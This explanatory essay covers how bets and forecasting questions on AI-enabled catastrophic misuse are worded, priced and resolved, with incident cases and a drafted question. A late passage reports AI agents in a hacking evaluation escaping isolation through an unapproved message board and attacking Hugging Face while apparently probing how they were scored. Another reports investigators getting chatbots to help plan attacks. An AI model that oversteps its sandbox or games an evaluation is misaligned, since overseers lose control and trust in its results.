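# Bets on AI-enabled catastrophic misuse: how the questions are written, settled and forecast

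## What these bets are and why people propose them

A bet on AI-enabled catastrophic misuse is a wager, forecast or traded contract about whether someone will deliberately use an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale. Accidents do not count as misuse here, nor do cases where an AI system acts against its user's wishes. People propose these bets because they disagree about whether such an event is at all likely, and because the evidence so far has not changed either side's view much.

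Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that renting out a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions becomes easy, one of them will sooner or later do it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his argument at length. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft AI share this fear, and in June 2026 they and Amodei signed an open letter urging the US Congress to require safeguards, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that almost every AI leader its journalists question in private names a killer pathogen as the worst risk.

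Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks this is an old argument applied to a new technology. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that since the 1980s people have said each advance in biotechnology would put such weapons within reach of the untrained. The need for tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot write down, held back past programmes, as did the labour of making many stages of work fit together. One Soviet plant had full written protocols and still took five years to reproduce a weapon designed elsewhere. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls for observing what scientists manage to do with AI rather than speculating about what it could do in theory.

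Much of the disagreement is about uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available tools, such as the internet. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with a mid-2025 chatbot and the others with the internet but no AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group finished the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. This gives sceptics some support, but a handful of successes in each group is too few to reveal a moderate effect, and the chatbot is now more than a year old.

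Arguments like this can run for years, partly because neither side has said what would prove it wrong. The claim that "AI will help someone kill a great many people" has no date, no number of deaths, and no threshold for how much help would count. The reply that the risk is "speculative" is just as hard to disprove. To bet, both sides have to write down a specific claim and give its probability.

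### Four forms of bet

The simplest form is a private wager between two people. The economist Bryan Caplan has one with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on whether AI will radically change the world. Under the terms given in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky risks one dollar to gain five, so he breaks even at a probability of one in six, or about 17%. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, so Karnofsky would also win if a nuclear war cut output to half its 2024 level.

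Every bet of this kind needs resolution criteria, which are the written rules that fix what counts as yes and which sources are authoritative. It also needs a resolver, the person, panel or institution that applies those rules. The resolver's decision that the answer is yes, no or void is called the resolution. In this wager the resolver is Caplan, one of the two parties, which works only because Karnofsky trusts him. The astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar private wager about a biological disaster.

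Metaculus users enter probabilities on forecasting questions (questions about the future with a deadline and written resolution criteria) without staking money. The site combines their answers and later scores them. Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) has stood at 25%, with 160 forecasters. That probability is high, but a hundred infections would be much smaller than a catastrophe, and the question's title does not mention AI. A related question, about an engineered pandemic that infects a billion people within five years of the arrival of human-level AI, stood at 3%.

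Kalshi and Polymarket are markets where people buy and sell yes/no contracts for real money. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders first put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By June the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million in shares traded, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. Epidemiologists the magazine interviewed thought the real chance was very low and read the price partly as a measure of public anxiety. Manifold runs the same kind of market with play money. Its contract *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which also requires the deaths to fall within three months, has traded at 5%.

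Researchers can also ask people for forecasts without having them bet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had gained several specific abilities, according to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. A forecast that rests on such an assumption is called a conditional forecast.

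The 0.3% is far lower than an estimate from another survey, but the two groups answered different questions, so the gap doesn't show whether they disagree much. Axios cites a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which 272 researchers saw a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a cyberattack could do that much damage without killing anyone.

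### How a price of 3 cents becomes a 3% chance

Suppose a contract trades at 3 cents and pays 100 cents if a defined attack happens before a deadline, and nothing otherwise. A buyer at that price breaks even on average if the true chance of an attack is 3%. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects the contract to return 10 cents on average, so buying it looks profitable. Someone who believes the chance is 1% would instead buy a "no" contract, which costs 97 cents and, by that estimate, returns 99 on average. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?* explains that the platform pairs two such people, whose stakes add up to the dollar that one of them will collect. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down, and the platforms present the price in cents as a percentage chance.

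This reading is rough for small probabilities. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller accepts. If buyers offer 1 cent and sellers want 5, the site shows 3%, even if nobody has traded at 3 cents, and a new buyer would have to pay 5. That four-cent gap would hardly matter on an even-odds question, but it is larger than the probability of a rare catastrophe.

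The price also doesn't have to equal the traders' average belief. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, describe a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders care only about expected profit and stake all they have. If they are equally rich, a price of 3 cents balances the market when 3% of them think the chance is above 3% and the other 97% think it is below. If the 3% put the chance only just above 3% and everyone else puts it at zero, the average belief is about *p*², or 0.09%, where *p* is the price. If the 3% are instead certain of the attack and everyone else puts the chance just under 3%, the average is about 2*p* − *p*², or 5.9%. In later models, where traders are more cautious and their beliefs are spread symmetrically, the price is in line with the average belief. Reading 3 cents as a 3% chance therefore depends on assumptions about how people bet, which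 can't be checked from the price alone.

Bürgi and colleagues examined about 46,000 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that events with higher prices happened more often. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. If the average loss were the same at 3 cents, those contracts would pay out a little more than 1% of the time. The study covers only about the last ten days before each market closed, so it is a weak guide to contracts that stay open for years. Kalshi contracts also trade in whole cents from 1 to 99, so the median expert's estimate of 0.3% a year would be below the lowest possible price.

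### Cowen's challenge and Krishnan's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argues that people worried about AI should back their belief with money. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, published in October 2024 on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he described a debate with people who expect AI to end the world. When asked whether they are short the market, meaning positioned to gain from a fall in prices, many such people say that nobody can short the apocalypse. Cowen answered that they could profit from the signs of deterioration that come first. If prices will give no warning at all, he reasoned, then no future event or argument will persuade even a few investors, and he wondered what a person could know today that would stay so unconvincing for twenty years.

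Cowen renewed the challenge in August 2026 with a specific trade. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he advises people who are worried to keep their ordinary investments and spend 5,000 or 10,000 dollars a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. He thinks most bad scenarios pass through intermediate catastrophes at which the holder could cash in. One critic replied that by the time anyone worried, AI systems would already control all infrastructure. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered that the critic was already worried, and that evidence strong enough to convince the critic should reach other people as it accumulates.

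This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to foresee a disaster that everyone else will miss, but it is less useful as investment advice. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, noted that the investment tips he gets from people worried about AI are mostly bullish, because they expect AI to transform the economy before it does anything terrible. On share prices, they agree with the optimists and disagree with people who think AI is a bubble. Interest rates are also ambiguous. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that explosive growth from well-behaved AI and the threat of extinction from badly behaved AI would both raise real interest rates, so an observer could not tell from a high rate which outcome investors had in mind.

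The mismatch is even worse for misuse. A put on a share index pays out in a recession that has nothing to do with AI, and it may pay nothing after an attack that kills thousands if AI profits lift the whole market that year. Someone who wants to bet on attacks therefore needs a contract whose payout depends directly on them.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, made a similar point from a finance perspective. He argues that a bet needs an identified outcome and a way to settle it, and that the bettor needs a view of how events will unfold as well as how they will end. Someone who is right about a crash can still run out of money as their options expire before it happens. Krishnan at first doubted people who said they had no way to bet, but he came to agree with some of them, because someone who expects a sudden end and cannot say how or when it will come has very little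 to bet on. For everyone else, he half-jokingly sketched custom products that a bank might create. One was an open-ended version of a catastrophe bond, which pays a high yield but loses its principal if a defined disaster occurs. Another split AI risk into layers, with misuse in the layer that takes the first losses.

### Why misuse is easier to bet on than extinction

Caplan has a second AI bet, with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, about human extinction. Since Yudkowsky could not collect after an extinction, Caplan paid him $100 in advance and gets back double, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around in 2030. A reader of Caplan's post at Econlib (2017) remarked that the two were also betting on interest rates and on whether anyone would remember to settle. Repaying double after thirteen years is equivalent to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and a person might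 accept those terms because he needs cash, whatever he thinks of AI.

Misuse bets rarely need such complicated arrangements. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but stock exchanges still traded, courts enforced contracts and banks moved money. After an attack that killed 100,000 people, or a million, most bettors would still be alive and able to spend their winnings or sue a loser who refused to pay. Misuse bets become hard to distinguish from extinction bets only when the death toll is extremely high. In a comment on the Manifold contract about the death of 5% of humanity, Yudkowsky wrote that in most such cases AI kills everyone. The contract could pay only in the narrower case where hundreds of millions die and Manifold still works. He thought the likeliest route was a person using an AI short of superintelligence to make a pandemic, and he asked whether that would even count.

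After a misuse attack, the parties to a bet could argue for years about what the attacker did with AI and whether it made any difference. Extinction bets avoid this problem because nobody would be left to dispute the wording. The first step in a misuse bet is therefore to define the event, and a resolver then has to decide whether it happened from whatever evidence investigators release. To estimate the chance of an attack, forecasters can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. They can also use proxy questions about earlier, measurable signs of danger, such as whether a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its developer or a government calls for stronger safeguards. They can check old forecasts against events with a measure such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and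 the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 3% scores 0.0009 if no attack comes and 0.94 if one does, and lower is better. Pricing comes last, because an investor who buys a bond against such an attack has to know its trigger, the condition that releases the payout, and that condition also has to be defined and settled.

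## Wording the question: the harm, the attacker and the part played by AI

Two forecasters may give probabilities of 3% and 0.01% because they disagree about the world or because they have different events in mind. The writer of a question about an AI-enabled attack must decide how much harm must occur and by when, whether to include accidents and acts by governments, and how much AI must have contributed. Each choice can change the probability severalfold. AI's contribution is the hardest to specify, and most open questions leave it out.

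### How much harm

Deaths are the simplest measure of harm, but sources can disagree about whether a low threshold was met. UNI's *NIA Files 7,500-Page Charge sheet Against 10 Accused* reports that Indian investigators counted 11 dead after a car bomb exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Business Today's *UNSC says Pakistan hand in Red Fort attack that killed 15 people* reports that a United Nations monitoring team put the toll at 15 in its next report. The UN's count would have met a threshold of 12 deaths and the Indian count would not, but a difference of four would rarely matter with a threshold of 1,000.

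"Casualties" usually includes the injured, so far smaller events qualify than if only deaths counted. Infections are a weaker measure still, since a hundred people can catch a disease and all recover. If the threshold is set in money, attacks that hurt nobody can qualify. Metaculus' *When will a biological attack against crops or livestock* (2022) requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, in 2021 dollars. A livestock disease could meet the damage threshold without killing anyone, and a question that either condition can satisfy is at least as likely to resolve yes as one that uses only the easier condition.

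A question needs a threshold of harm because small attacks are common. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after Covid-19, draws on a database that held 107 bioterrorist incidents by 2017, none of them close to a catastrophe. Adjectives alone don't set a clear threshold. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance to a "significant" bioterror attack by 2025 in Metaculus' *Pandemic series*, and 15% to a "devastating" one in a companion question from the *Pandemic series* by the user Anthony. The questions drew 132 and 131 forecasters respectively.

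Research on terrorism gives a rough idea of how fast the probability should fall as the threshold rises. Clauset and Woodard (*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, 2012) analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimated an 11% to 35% chance that such a period would contain at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. The estimate is this high because attack sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill a few people, but enormous ones are much more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as human heights do.

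In the simplest heavy-tailed model, a power law with exponent α, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−(α − 1). Clauset, Shalizi and Newman put α at about 2.4 for terrorist attacks in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009). With that value, raising the death threshold tenfold cuts the expected number of qualifying attacks by a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25.

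Two people who agree completely about terrorism could still give answers that differ by a factor of 20 if one takes "mass-casualty attack" to mean a thousand deaths and the other takes it to mean ten thousand. If attacks continue at their 1968–2007 rate, the chance of at least one attack in a decade that kills 1,000 or more people is 13% to 39%. For 3,000 deaths, about the size of the September 2001 attacks, the chance is 3% to 10%, and for 10,000 deaths it is 0.5% to 2%.

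Researchers dispute how far up the scale this arithmetic holds. A published *Discussion* (2014) of the paper objects to predicting rare events from past events alone. One difficulty it lists is deciding what counts as a terrorist event, which comes before choosing a model. Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2014) points to the smoothness of the global distribution, which suggests to them that the frequency of much smaller attacks can give accurate estimates for large ones.

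The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to catastrophic biological attacks. The power law, extended to 100,000 deaths, gives a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.008%, roughly 40 to 140 times lower than the median expert's 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The experts may be too worried, and the event they forecast is broader than terrorism. But the attacks in the historical data are overwhelmingly bombings and shootings, whose harm stops when the attack stops. A curve fitted to them doesn't account for a disease that spreads from person to person and can go on killing long after its release.

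### The time window

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years and 3% over ten. The experts' conditional forecast is also 1.5%, but for a single year, so it implies a yearly risk five times as high.

The question also needs to say whether the attack or the deaths must fall within the time window. An attacker might release a pathogen in December 2028 that causes most of its deaths in 2029. This attack might not count if the deaths have to occur in 2028. If only the release has to occur then, the attack counts, but nobody can settle the question on 1 January 2029. A sensible rule is to date the attack by its start and count deaths over a fixed period afterwards.

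Some questions cover a period whose start depends on another event. The period in Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will an engineered pandemic* (2024) starts when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, arrives. A resolver has to decide when that happened, and people argue about the date as much as about the risk. The question also closes at the start of 2036, so if AGI arrives after the start of 2031, the five years will not be over by then.

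The question about crops and livestock asks for the date of an attack instead of setting a deadline. Metaculus schedules its resolution for 2102, when few of the forecasters will be alive. Thirteen forecasters gave a median date of August 2052 and a 16.4% chance that the attack comes after 2100. After two more people joined, the median was September 2045. A seven-year shift after so few new forecasts is a reason to give little weight to either date.

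### Accident or intent, state or non-state

Misuse is deliberate, but the best-known biological questions also cover accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a "human-caused" epidemic, which includes one caused by an accidental laboratory leak. The median expert's answer was 0.3%, so that is the upper limit on the probability that expert could give to attacks alone. Two experts could both answer 0.3% and still disagree sharply about AI misuse, because one thinks nearly all the danger comes from careless research and the other thinks it comes from terrorists.

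The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) covers both accidents and attacks, by governments or anyone else, and includes diseases of animals and plants. The disease agent must be engineered, and one that already exists in the same form outside a laboratory does not count. If terrorists killed a million people by spreading a natural disease, the answer would be no, but an accidental leak of a well-meaning scientist's engineered virus could make it yes. This design suits a question about bioengineering, but it means the forecast is not an estimate of the chance of bioterrorism.

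Limiting the question to attackers outside government suits people who worry about misuse, since they mostly have individuals and small groups in mind. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* narrows the attacker further, to people acting alone, and starts from a yearly risk of 0.15%. The limit is harder to apply to groups that a government shelters or pays. After the Red Fort attack, the UN team wrote only that the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed was "reported to be linked" to it, but the Business Today headline described a "Pakistan hand". Six months later the team attributed the same attack to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, according to Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast that killed 11 to AL-Qaida's AQIS* (2026). A question that required "a non-state actor" would have resolved the same way under either attribution, but only if its author had said in advance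 that foreign backing makes no difference.

The table sets out the main questions side by side. For the Metaculus questions it follows the wording of their titles.

| Question | Harm | Window | Accident or intent | Attacker | AI's role | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | "High consequence" outbreak of an engineered agent in people, animals or plants | February 2025 to the end of 2029 | Both | State or non-state | None | – |
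| Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | Both ("human-caused") | Anyone | None in the event; some forecasts assume new AI abilities | 0.3%, rising to 1.5% |
| Metaculus, synthetic weapons | 100 people infected | By 2030 | Intent ("weapons") | Not in title | None | 24% |
| Metaculus, crops or livestock | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Open; forecasters give a date | Intent ("attack") | Not in title | None | Median 2052, later 2045 |
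| Metaculus, engineered pandemic | One billion people infected | Within five years of AGI | Not in title | Not in title | Starts the clock | 5%, later 3% |
| Metaculus, bioterror | "Significant" or "devastating" attack | By 2025 | Intent ("bioterror") | Not in title | None | 50% and 15% |

None of these events requires an attacker to have used AI. The Forecasting Research Institute includes AI only as an assumption in its conditional forecasts. That works for a survey, where no payout depends on the assumption, but a bet on AI-enabled misuse has to make the attacker's use of AI part of the event.

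### Four standards of AI involvement

A question could set the bar for AI's part at any of four heights:

1. *Use.* The attacker used an AI system at some point while preparing or carrying out the attack.
2. *Relevant help.* The system gave the attacker information, code, designs or advice that bore on the attack itself.
3. *Material help.* That help made a difference: the attack was deadlier, came sooner, or was more likely to succeed than it would have been with the attacker's other resources.
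4. *Necessity.* Without AI the attack would have failed or never happened.

AI use is the easiest to prove, since a chat log is enough, but it will soon be uninformative. As chatbots become ordinary tools, nearly every attacker will have used one for something, just as nearly every attacker now has a phone. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way but doubts that AI will make attacks more numerous or more successful. If Dass is right, a question that requires only AI use will become a question about whether any attack will happen.

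A question that requires AI to have been necessary to the attack comes closest to what people fear, but necessity is nearly impossible to prove. A resolver would have to show that an attacker who got instructions from a chatbot would not have found them in a book, through a search engine or from a friend. The attacker's own account is often unavailable because the attacker is dead, and a living attacker has reasons to lie.

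Much of the public argument is between people who have different standards in mind. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that in many discussions people ask whether AI provides information a person could not get otherwise, which is close to a standard of necessity. Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, accepted that a determined person will find most information eventually, but said that AI changes "speed, ease and comprehensiveness", which is material help. The two remarks are compatible, and a bet between Hadley and the sceptics Neves describes would depend on which standard the wording used.

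Material help is the best of the four for a bet, but it requires comparing the attack with what the attacker could have done using other resources. Most studies of uplift use the internet without AI as the comparison. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, however, so an attacker who only searched the web may have had AI help without noticing. A question should therefore name the resources it uses for comparison, for instance published documents, ordinary web pages and the people the attacker already knew.

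### The share of attacks owed to AI

Epidemiologists have a formula for the share of cases of a disease among exposed people that exist because of the exposure, and it carries over to attacks. Let RR, the relative risk, be the risk with AI divided by the risk without it. Then:

share owed to AI = (risk with AI − risk without AI) ÷ risk with AI = 1 − 1/RR

If the risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, RR is 5 and the share is 1 − 1/5, or 80%. Over a thousand years, there would be three such epidemics on average at the lower risk and fifteen at the higher risk, so twelve of the fifteen would be extra. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar result. In its scenario where AI helps many more people with science degrees, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which makes the share 85%. Safeguards lower the share. The Forecasting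 Research Institute's experts estimated a yearly risk of 0.4% when they assumed a different set of dangerous AI abilities and two protective measures, which makes the share 25%.

The 80% depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the two risks differ only because of AI. The 0.3% was the experts' forecast for the real 2028, when language models already exist, so it isn't an estimate of the risk without AI. At best, the 80% is the share of the risk due to AI's additional abilities. A conditional forecast can also rise for reasons other than the effects of the condition. An expert told that AI has matched top virologists on a test may infer that biotechnology in general has advanced faster than expected, and raise the estimate partly for that reason.

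The 0.3% and the 1.5% are also medians, so they need not come from the same person, and using them in the formula can mislead. For example, one expert might go from 0.1% to 1.5%, another from 0.3% to 0.4%, and a third from 2% to 3%. The median is then 0.3% before and 1.5% after, so the formula gives 80%. Applied to each expert in turn, it gives 93%, 25% and 33%, with a median of 33%. Calculating the share for each forecaster before taking the median avoids this problem.

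The formula uses the net change in the number of epidemics. If AI caused fourteen new epidemics and, through better vaccines or policing, prevented two of the original three, the total would again be fifteen. The formula would still give 80%, although AI would have caused fourteen of the fifteen, or 93%. AI may also have contributed to attacks that would have happened anyway, for example by bringing them forward a month. The 80% leaves these attacks out because they are not extra, but they might well meet the standard of material help.

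The share of attacks due to AI is useful before an attack, to estimate how often a question with a strict AI clause will resolve yes when the same question without the clause does. Using it to settle a bet would be a mistake, because it ignores the evidence a resolver should examine. If the share is 80%, the formula gives that figure both for an attacker who spent six months consulting a chatbot and for one who never owned a computer. Settling the bet this way would also let forecasts decide the bet that was supposed to test them. Some American courts have made this kind of inference about toxic chemicals, reasoning that a chemical probably caused a given illness if the relative risk is above 2, since the share is then above one half.

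### Incidents so far

People have already used AI in real attacks, though none on the scale these bets are about. Those attacks are the best available test of the four standards.

Two cases from 2025 show how minor the "use" of AI in an attack can be. According to DW, a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at school. A manifesto explains an attack but doesn't make it more dangerous. DW also reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had ChatGPT make pictures of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. That fire destroyed thousands of buildings and caused many billions of dollars in damage. If a court finds that he set it on purpose, a question about "an attack involving AI that causes at least $1 billion in damage" should already have resolved yes, though neither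 side of the argument would think they had learned anything from it.

On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reported that the ChatGPT searches police recovered included questions about explosives and ammunition. That would be enough for a question that requires AI to have given relevant help. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reported that the sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer", but experts interviewed for Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a cause for concern. It looks doubtful that the help was material, because the attacker was a Green Beret with two deployments to Afghanistan, he asked ChatGPT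 only the day before he rented the truck, and the explosion caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel. He shot himself just before the explosion, so the death count would be one if it includes attackers and zero otherwise.

The car bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 is similar. The bomber killed himself and injured four people. In a complaint against an alleged accomplice, federal investigators said that the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives and that the accomplice had sent him chemicals. Anyone arguing that AI was necessary to the attack would have to explain why a bomber with an interest in explosives and an alleged human supplier also needed a chatbot.

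Red Fort is the deadliest of the bombings and the case in which official documents and loose summaries differ most. Investigators allege that one of the accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosive devices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA: Red Fort Terror Module Used AI To Make IEDs*. But India TV's *Red Fort blast accused used AI platforms for terror engineering* (2026) describes a rocket device that the group had tested in a forest in Kashmir, whereas the bomb that killed people in Delhi was in a car. Evidence that AI helped with the rocket does not show that it helped with the car bomb. The OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents that the OECD labels as AI-generated text, nonetheless calls AI's role "pivotal" and says the rockets and drones were used in the deadly attack. A question that named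 "a recognised AI incident database" as its source could have been settled as "yes" on the basis of this entry.

The evidence about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 is more detailed, but so far it comes largely from people suing OpenAI. Their amended lawsuit describes ChatGPT helping the shooter to 3D-print a high-capacity magazine and writing elaborate shooting scenarios, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026). Chat logs in a court filing show that it also helped her evade detection, as ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reported. If the logs are accurate, this is the best candidate for material help among attacks by individuals, because an attacker who goes unnoticed is more likely to succeed. No simple wording of a question handles OpenAI's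 failure to alert the police despite internal warnings, which McQue (2026) reported in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*. That failure may have mattered as much as ChatGPT's answers, but it was not help from an AI system, so a question about uplift should leave it out.

The best evidence on organised groups is a study of the Nigerian insurgents Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, described in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members, who said that both main factions had dedicated AI units. They credited AI with more powerful explosives and with teaching commanders to send smaller, better-coordinated forces. These are first-hand claims of material help, but they rely on memory, and the former members cannot know how the same attacks would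 have gone without AI. Juelich does not measure how much AI helped or claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. Five months earlier, the UN team had written that terrorists' growing skill with AI, mostly in propaganda, was not "a step change in capability".

AI comes closest to being necessary in cyberattacks, because it can do the work itself. Australian police allege that a chatbot wrote code for a man accused of breaching court data and gave him "coaching" (*Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach*, Information Age, 2026). In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a larger case, in which a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Even there, AI may not have been necessary, since a state can hire hackers. A question limited to non-state attackers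 would exclude this case whatever part AI played.

Running totals need care for the same reasons. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker (2026) lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", "linked to" more than 70 deaths. Those deaths are added up across many attacks, and "linked to" is a much weaker claim than "caused by". *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Plots include attacks that never happened. In August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager they suspected of planning a school attack with AI's help, and nobody was hurt.

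Tests are even further from an attack. In November 2026, US government investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026). The result shows that someone who asks for relevant help can get it, but not whether the help would have worked.

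### When no person directs the attack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

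An attack by runaway agents is the strongest case under the four standards. It meets even the necessity standard, because it would not have happened without AI. But it is not misuse, because nobody used the agents to cause harm. The standards measure how much AI contributed, not whether a person was behind the attack. A question worded only as "an attack that would not have happened without AI" would therefore pay out to someone who bet on terrorists even if runaway agents caused the disaster.

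The fix is to require separately that a person intended serious harm and directed the AI toward it. This settles the Hugging Face case, but intermediate cases are harder. A criminal who means harm but not deaths might tell an agent to extort money from a hospital, and the agent might shut down equipment that patients need. Someone else might give an agent a lawful goal with reckless instructions. Question writers could reasonably count cases where the person meant to injure people or knew that injury was likely, and exclude those where the AI chose the harmful act on its own. Bettors who care about both kinds of disaster can write a separate question for each.

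### A question drafted badly, then well

Here is a question of the kind that people often propose in an argument:

> Will terrorists use AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030?

Almost any outcome would start a dispute. Someone could claim a yes today on the strength of the 70 deaths in Tech Against Terrorism's tracker. After an attack that killed 50,000 people, someone else could claim a no, on the grounds that the attacker had no political aim or that a search engine would have served as well. A better version is much longer:

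> Will an attack that begins between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 (UTC) kill at least 1,000 people, with material help from an AI system? An attack is one operation, planned as a whole by the same people, who meant to injure others or knew that injury was likely. Accidents do not count, nor do harmful acts that an AI system chose without a person directing it toward harm. The attackers can be any person or group, including one that a state funds or shelters, but not a state's own armed forces, police or intelligence services. Deaths count if people other than the attackers die of the attack's direct effects within twelve months of its start. If the weapon is a disease, this includes people who catch it from others. An AI system is a model that generates text, code, images or designs in response to instructions, or an agent built on one. Its help is material if the attackers used information,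 code, designs, advice or actions from it that bore on this attack, and if this more likely than not made the attack deadlier, sooner or more likely to succeed than it would have been with published documents, ordinary web pages and the people they already knew. Help can be material even if the attack was possible without AI. Only evidence made public by 31 December 2031 counts, and if it does not establish material help, the answer is no.

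The reworded question replaces "terrorists" with a description of who is excluded, because a motive is hard to establish and makes no difference to the victims. The clause on funded groups deals with disputes like the one over who was behind the Red Fort attack. "Catastrophe" is replaced with 1,000 deaths in one operation, so that dozens of small attacks can't be added together to reach the threshold. Leaving out the attackers' own deaths matters little at this threshold, but it would matter a lot if someone reused the text with a threshold of one death.

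The threshold of 1,000 deaths is a compromise. At the historical rate, the chance of any terrorist attack killing that many people in three years is about 4% to 14%, with or without AI. That is high enough for forecasters to tell a good estimate from a bad one. At 10,000 deaths, the chance would be about 0.2% to 0.6%. People who disagree about pandemics should ask the question again at 100,000 deaths, changing nothing else, so that any difference between the two forecasts comes from the threshold.

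"By 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, so the new dates remove the ambiguity. The window starts in the future so that no past incident can count. Counting deaths over twelve months allows for a slow epidemic, and the two years after the window closes allow for slow investigations. Police connected the Las Vegas bomber to ChatGPT within a week, but the Red Fort charge sheet took six months, and chat logs from Tumbler Ridge were still emerging in court ten months after the shooting.

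The revised question replaces "use AI" with material help and spells out the comparison. The help must bear on this attack, which excludes the Pirkkala manifesto and advice on a weapon the attackers never used, as may have happened at Red Fort. The attackers must also have used the help, which excludes a chatbot's answer that they read and ignored. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", so the resolver doesn't need to be certain. The definition of an AI system excludes spelling checkers and satellite navigation.

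Under the rule on evidence, the question resolves no if the attacker deletes every log, even if AI was decisive. The question will therefore understate the risk somewhat, and forecasters should lower their answers to match. The draft also still lacks a named resolver and a list of the declarations that would count as proof.

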